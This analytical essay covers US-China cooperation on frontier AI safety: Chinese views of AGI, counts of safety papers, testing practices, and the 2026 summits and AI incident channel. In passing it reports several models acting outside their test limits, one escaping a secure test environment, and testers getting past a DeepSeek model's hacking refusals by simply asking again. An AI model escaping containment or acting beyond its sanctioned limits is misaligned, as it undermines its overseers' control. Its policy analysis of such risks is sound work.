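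In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay from spring 2026, Zilan Qian argues that Chinese researchers also picture the path to AGI differently. American laboratories mostly expect a software-driven intelligence explosion, with AI writing the code for its own successors. Many Chinese scientists and company founders instead describe AI improving through contact with the physical world. A model takes in images and sound as well as text, predicts what its actions will do, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. Robots and factories slow this loop down. Qian thinks the theory stems partly from China's shortage of advanced chips and its strength in robotics.

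A year earlier, CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had collected similar views from leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone could reach general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, compared China's achievements with such models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. The CSET team also identified 24 Chinese research papers on the models' shortcomings, but because it had searched for such papers, the number shows that this school of thought exists, not that it dominates. The team also noted that the government funds research on putting "values" into AI, partly for safety and partly so that advanced systems reflect the needs of the state. An American alignment researcher would recognize the first aim but probably object to the second.

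Someone who expects AGI to arrive slowly, through robots, has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control. But people can doubt the American route and still take the danger seriously. Zeng Yi is building a brain-inspired alternative to language models, and he asked in the *People's Daily* for development to slow down. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial to AGI and has warned of human extinction.

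Qian also warns against inferring too much from vocabulary. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and in February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Colville says the same words may hide different aims, but developers can also be working on the same thing without using the same term.

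### Counting papers

Research output is a check that depends less on rhetoric. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language papers on AI safety by the country of their authors' institutions. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 6,772 papers with Chinese authors, 12 percent of the world total, and 11,829 with American authors, or 21 percent. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent. Tsinghua University published 588 papers, more than any other institution except Carnegie Mellon.

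The quality gap was wider. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier count covering 2018 to 2023, found American authors on 44 percent of the most-cited safety papers and Chinese authors on 18 percent. Chinese authors were also less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole. But safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research worldwide, so neither country was devoting much of its research to it.

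These figures count against a strong version of the free-riding charge, since a country that produces thousands of safety papers is contributing something. They are much weaker evidence about work on frontier AI risk, because ETO deliberately used a very broad definition covering safety, security and related concerns, which gives the English count the same ambiguity as *anquan*. The count also omits papers that appeared only in Chinese. Chorzempa was talking about companies, which publish far less than universities. Tencent had 162 papers in the later count and Alibaba 125, against 326 for Microsoft.

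### What Chinese developers do

Sheehan and Singer do not deny that Beijing puts content control first. The reply to Colville is that a government can censor chatbots and worry about catastrophe at the same time. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a 2026 study of Chinese media, illustrates this. It examined how Chinese outlets covered four well-known Western essays on superintelligence and found urgent, credible summaries that often avoided mentioning CCP control.

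Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three prominent scientists, draws mostly on speeches they gave in Chinese, to audiences in China, with no English publicity. This is further evidence against the idea that Chinese warnings are a show for foreigners. The essay also offers the skeptics some support. One of the three, Huang Tiejun, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, yet the Beijing academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research.

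In October 2026 Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Content control can't explain Moonshot's decision to curb its model's hacking ability, because finding software flaws has nothing to do with what a chatbot says about Taiwan. Moonshot gave up fairly little, though, and the filtered model is still better at hacking than the one it replaced. The motive is also uncertain. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, linked the move to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. But about a week earlier, Beijing had proposed banning exports of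 technology that generates malware with AI and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot may have been thinking of criminals, the export rules or both.

Other companies took smaller steps during the year. Thirteen signed safety commitments for AI agents in February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. *AI Safety in China* reported in the autumn that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

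Chinese developers still publish less about their safety work than the leading American ones. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. The five companies it credits with fuller safety frameworks are all American or American-owned. The institute adds that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so some of this openness may also be compliance. The overall grades don't divide neatly by country. DeepSeek failed, but so did Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) places Z.ai and Alibaba directly behind Meta and ahead of xAI.

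State-backed testers look for misuse but rarely name the models that fail. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu on the safety of the code they write, and judged two high-risk and nine medium-risk. Concordia AI reports that testers without expertise got working attack code in about a third of their attempts. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding points out that most of the reported results are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell which company to worry about. Ding also cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who says Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

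The British institute's study found that testers could get past a DeepSeek model's refusals to help with hacking by asking a few more times. Colville blames such weaknesses partly on American chip controls, which leave Chinese laboratories so short of computing power that they put building models ahead of testing them. If Colville is right, poor safeguards reflect a shortage of computing power at least as much as different aims.

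### Where the two readings predict different things

Both readings predict that Chinese officials will keep warning about loss of control while censoring chatbots, so more warnings or censorship won't show which reading is right. Models that are politically obedient but dangerous provide a better test. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. If the CAC held back a later model for being too good at biology or hacking, even though it gave the answers officials want about Taiwan, the decision would be hard to explain under Colville's reading.

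A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that limits on foreign access to Chinese models could reflect either real worry about alignment or a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad. A rule that kept a dangerous model from foreigners but let any Chinese company download it would point to a wish to protect know-how, while a rule that also applied at home would point to worry about alignment.

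Testing may provide an answer sooner. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI, and planned to issue certificates and publicize results after a round of tests that summer. Sheehan and Singer's case would be stronger if CAICT named the models that failed, and stronger still if regulators required models to pass those tests before launch, as they already do with the 2,000 questions.

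## Which kinds of convergence the analysts think feasible

American officials do not have to settle that dispute before they talk to their Chinese counterparts. Whatever Beijing's motives, the two countries could learn what each other is doing about frontier AI risk, exchange ways of testing for it, make their standards and tests compatible, slow development together, or sign a binding agreement. Each step requires more than the one before. The specialists are fairly hopeful about the first two steps but expect very little soon from a joint slowdown or a treaty.

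### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes the fullest case for starting small. It was published on July 23, two months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", the two countries keep competing, but each makes its own systems safer because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. In his view, the most important decisions are domestic, and talks are meant to improve safety work on both sides and show each government which precautions the other takes or omits.

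Better safety work in either China or the United States helps people in both countries, because a catastrophe in one could spread to the other. Knowing about the other side's precautions also helps, because leaders who have no information about a rival's safety tests will assume that it runs none and is racing ahead, which tempts them to drop their own.

None of this requires trust, which Sheehan considers unrealistic and unnecessary. The Americans can't rely on a Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. The Americans would gain confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, and could combine that with an analysis of China's interests to predict what it might do. However, the best-informed people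 in the room may not be the ones who make the decisions, as the gap between CnAISDA's worried experts and its more cautious government backers suggests.

Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse any Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for looser American controls on chip exports. Making advanced AI safe is an unsolved problem that keeps changing, and a government that worked on it only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. It could also easily withdraw the concession after the next quarrel over chips. But refusing such offers would deprive Washington of one of its strongest means of pressure.

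Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus because nobody yet knows what they should require. Even the leading scientists can't say how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so he cares more about both countries getting better at it than about them doing the same things. He also thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now.

Each side could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Chinese officials know more about how regulation works in practice, including how to register and test models and keep technical standards up to date without greatly slowing the industry. Sheehan wants Americans to study China's regulatory system without copying it, since much of it conflicts with free speech and limits on state power. That would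 make the two countries' rules similar only in some areas, mostly in procedure.

### When a state should want its rival to be safer

Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. Sheehan imagines one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and says it is probably the kind "we would want even our adversaries to adopt".

Whether a state should share the technique depends on how much harm it expects and how much it values its advantage, as well as on the two percentages. Suppose American analysts expect accidents and misuse involving Chinese models to do 100 units of damage to the United States, and think it loses 4 units of advantage for each extra percent of Chinese capability. Sharing the technique then prevents 25 units of damage and gives up 8 units of advantage. If the United States lost 15 units for each percent instead, it would give up 30 and do better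 to keep the technique to itself. A state should therefore share when the harm it avoids at home outweighs the advantage it gives up. This is more likely with a danger that crosses borders, such as an engineered pathogen, than with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to Chinese patients.

Nobody can measure either percentage with much precision, and "safer" can mean several things. A method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably reduces the danger of losing control of it, but it could also help a developer censor the model or use it in an attack.

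Nuclear rivals faced a similar choice. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorization, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt it. In the 1990s, Washington declined to help China with it. Ding attributes the difference to the technology as well as to politics. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex safeguard usually requires engineers from both sides to work together, which takes established relationships and can reveal more about the weapons.

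RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same precedent but reaches a more cautious conclusion than Sheehan does. Its analysts agree that the United States may want to keep competitors safer in its own interest, but they think it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting. Sheehan considers technical talks "delicate but doable", and would limit them to general approaches to testing if the details proved too risky. On Ding's account, that limit would make the talks less useful, because a competent rival could most easily work out the general approaches alone.

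Ding has also looked at how China manages dangerous technology at home. He told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. AI may not follow the same course, since both of those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. But the record is a reason to doubt that China is careless with every technology it badly wants.

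### What compatible tests would require

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Ding and his coauthors, identifies where talks could start by comparing more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, read in the original languages. The paper sorts their contents by risk and by proposed remedy, such as setting up new institutions. It finds overlap in concerns about unreliable systems and a lack of transparency, and in support for involving many kinds of stakeholders.

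These are useful subjects for a meeting, but they are only distantly related to loss of control. The study's method can show that drafters in both countries mention reliability, but not whether anyone enforces it or whether reliability in China means that a chatbot consistently avoids discussing Taiwan. The study also appeared in May 2025, before Framework 2.0 made weapons and loss of control a much larger part of Chinese policy.

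Chinese and American laboratories differ more in their testing than in their documents. On the ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the May summit, Sheehan said that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were "nowhere near the level" of American laboratories' tests. He explained that Chinese companies face so many legal obligations that they don't add voluntary tests, while American companies historically faced few obligations and focused on voluntary work. He therefore favored working-level talks on testing. His proposal did not include joint testing, and each country would still test its own models for its own reasons.

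The two sides may want to test for different things first. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Chinese experts have been more skeptical about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because China, unlike the United States, doesn't see itself as the main target of foreign terrorists. He called this a "half-baked take", and Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, thought it was a bad one. Gewirtz pointed out that the party plans obsessively for worst cases, and thought the skepticism came from assumptions about how much AI adds to existing dangers. If he is right, a convincing demonstration of what a model can do might change Chinese priorities, which would be much harder if they came from China's sense of who its enemies are.

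Before American and Chinese officials could rely on each other's test results, testers in both countries would have to agree on which danger they were measuring and what counted as a failure. They would have to try equally hard to make the model misbehave, because any model looks safe if testers make too little effort. They would have to state exactly which version they tested and which safeguards were switched on. They would also have to tell each other which models failed, whereas China's main state-backed tester leaves most models unnamed in its published results. They would not have to share the test questions, some of which could teach a reader how to build a weapon.

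*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Singer coauthored, examines whether such work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. These risks vary by subject, and the paper rates shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Joint work on verification also has a precedent in the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear commitments.

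China's political content controls rule out the more ambitious forms of compatibility. No Western government could accept a general Chinese safety certificate as equivalent to its own, because Chinese approval depends partly on whether a model handles political questions as the party wishes. For the same reason, the two sides can't share one overall safety score or automatically recognize each other's permission to launch a model. They could still compare test results for biology, hacking and the evasion of human control if Chinese testers reported them separately from the political results.

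Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that in early 2026 Chinese standard-setters created a working group on AI safety/security under Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Lab. If the group writes separate standards for frontier risks, foreign testers will have specific Chinese standards to compare with their own.

### Pacing and binding agreements

Pacing is much harder than any of this because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each country would want proof that the other had slowed as well. Better tests, by contrast, make a laboratory safer even if its rivals do nothing.

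In May, Sheehan said he had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each side holds back because the other does. The obstacles are political as well as technical. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. Chinese officials responded to Dario Amodei's appeal for pacing by attacking its claims about China, and Beijing objects to any measure that could stop it from catching up (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing would see a slowdown that preserved an American lead as such a measure, but a slowdown that let China catch up would defeat Amodei's purpose.

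A treaty would face the same difficulty and would also be hard to enforce. None of these specialists rules one out forever. They disagree mainly about how hard governments should push for one now.

### The summits of 2026

The year's diplomacy is a first test of these judgments. AI returned to the agenda after Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. Gewirtz said that Trump officials who had mocked AI safety began to take it more seriously, and Sheehan had the impression that Washington, not Beijing, was pressing for talks. After the Beijing summit in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

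Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thought Beijing had a real incentive of its own to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Lee wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or a pretext for restrictions, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wanted Washington to consider going further and bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. That would mean sharing capability as well as safety, a much harder case than Sheehan's 25 and 2 percent.

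On September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said the system would not require strategic trust because it rested on shared vulnerabilities. His reasoning is close to Sheehan's. Both countries had incidents to report by then. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had acted outside the limits of their tests, and so had Moonshot's Kimi K3.

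Trump publicly undercut the effort. On September 22 he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. Two days later he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

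On September 26, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Its seventh item records that the two sides agreed to establish both the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The ministry scheduled the next exchange for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Jeffrey Prescott (2026) thought the summit a dangerous waste. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, he wrote that Trump, Xi and the industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". The heads of American AI companies attended a state dinner in the same week that OpenAI announced it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them escaped a secure test environment. Prescott feared that the hotline might amount to Bessent and He agreeing to pick up their phones, and cited a report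 that China had not signed on. The ministry's list, released four days before his article, showed that it had. His complaint about the missing details still holds, because the list doesn't specify who would answer, what counts as an incident or how quickly a government must report one.

Earlier channels give reason to worry about whether this one will be used effectively. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that he questioned whether governments would use the new channel effectively, and that it gave companies no role. That is a serious omission, since a company will usually be the first to know that its model has escaped. In May, Sheehan had been just as doubtful about a hotline on which the two sides would call each other as soon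 as something went wrong. The September agreement shows that he was too pessimistic about whether a channel would be announced, but not yet whether the two sides will use it.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump told Fox News that both men supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. Before the meeting, he had said at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. The statements are compatible if Trump wants national rules without an international regulator, which would leave room for the two countries to pursue safety in parallel.

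The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a guardrails agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel.

It also does not mention an agreement that Bessent presented the next day as a major achievement. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He may have been referring to Xi's general sentence about human control, or to a separate understanding that Beijing chose not to publicize. Neither government has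 explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Until China confirms the pledge, it rests on an American account of the conversation. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

One part of Sheehan's advice did hold up over the year. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. This is a small sign that AI safety can be kept separate from chip controls, though Xi conceded nothing by making the call.

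### Whether parallel work is enough

Prescott accepts that an understanding "even in parallel" could reduce the risk, so he is criticizing the leaders more than Sheehan. But his account shows that safety in parallel works only if both governments want to reduce the danger at home. The specialists have mostly debated whether China does, but in 2026 it was also unclear whether the United States did. The Trump administration created a nominally voluntary review of new models before release and briefly restricted Anthropic's Fable model, while the president compared worries about AI safety to a hoax.

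Self-interest also won't always make governments cautious enough. A government has good reason to protect its own people, but much less reason to take precautions that mainly protect foreigners. It won't slow down alone if it expects a rival to use the time to overtake it. Better information can even make matters worse. If talks confirmed that Chinese laboratories do little testing for frontier risks, American leaders might conclude that they were right to assume the worst.

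Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient". The two countries would then have to adapt quickly, which they could do only if some groundwork already existed. RAND's analysts conclude from the nuclear case that a history of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. A treaty on AI would need people on both sides who already understood each other's tests well enough to check compliance.
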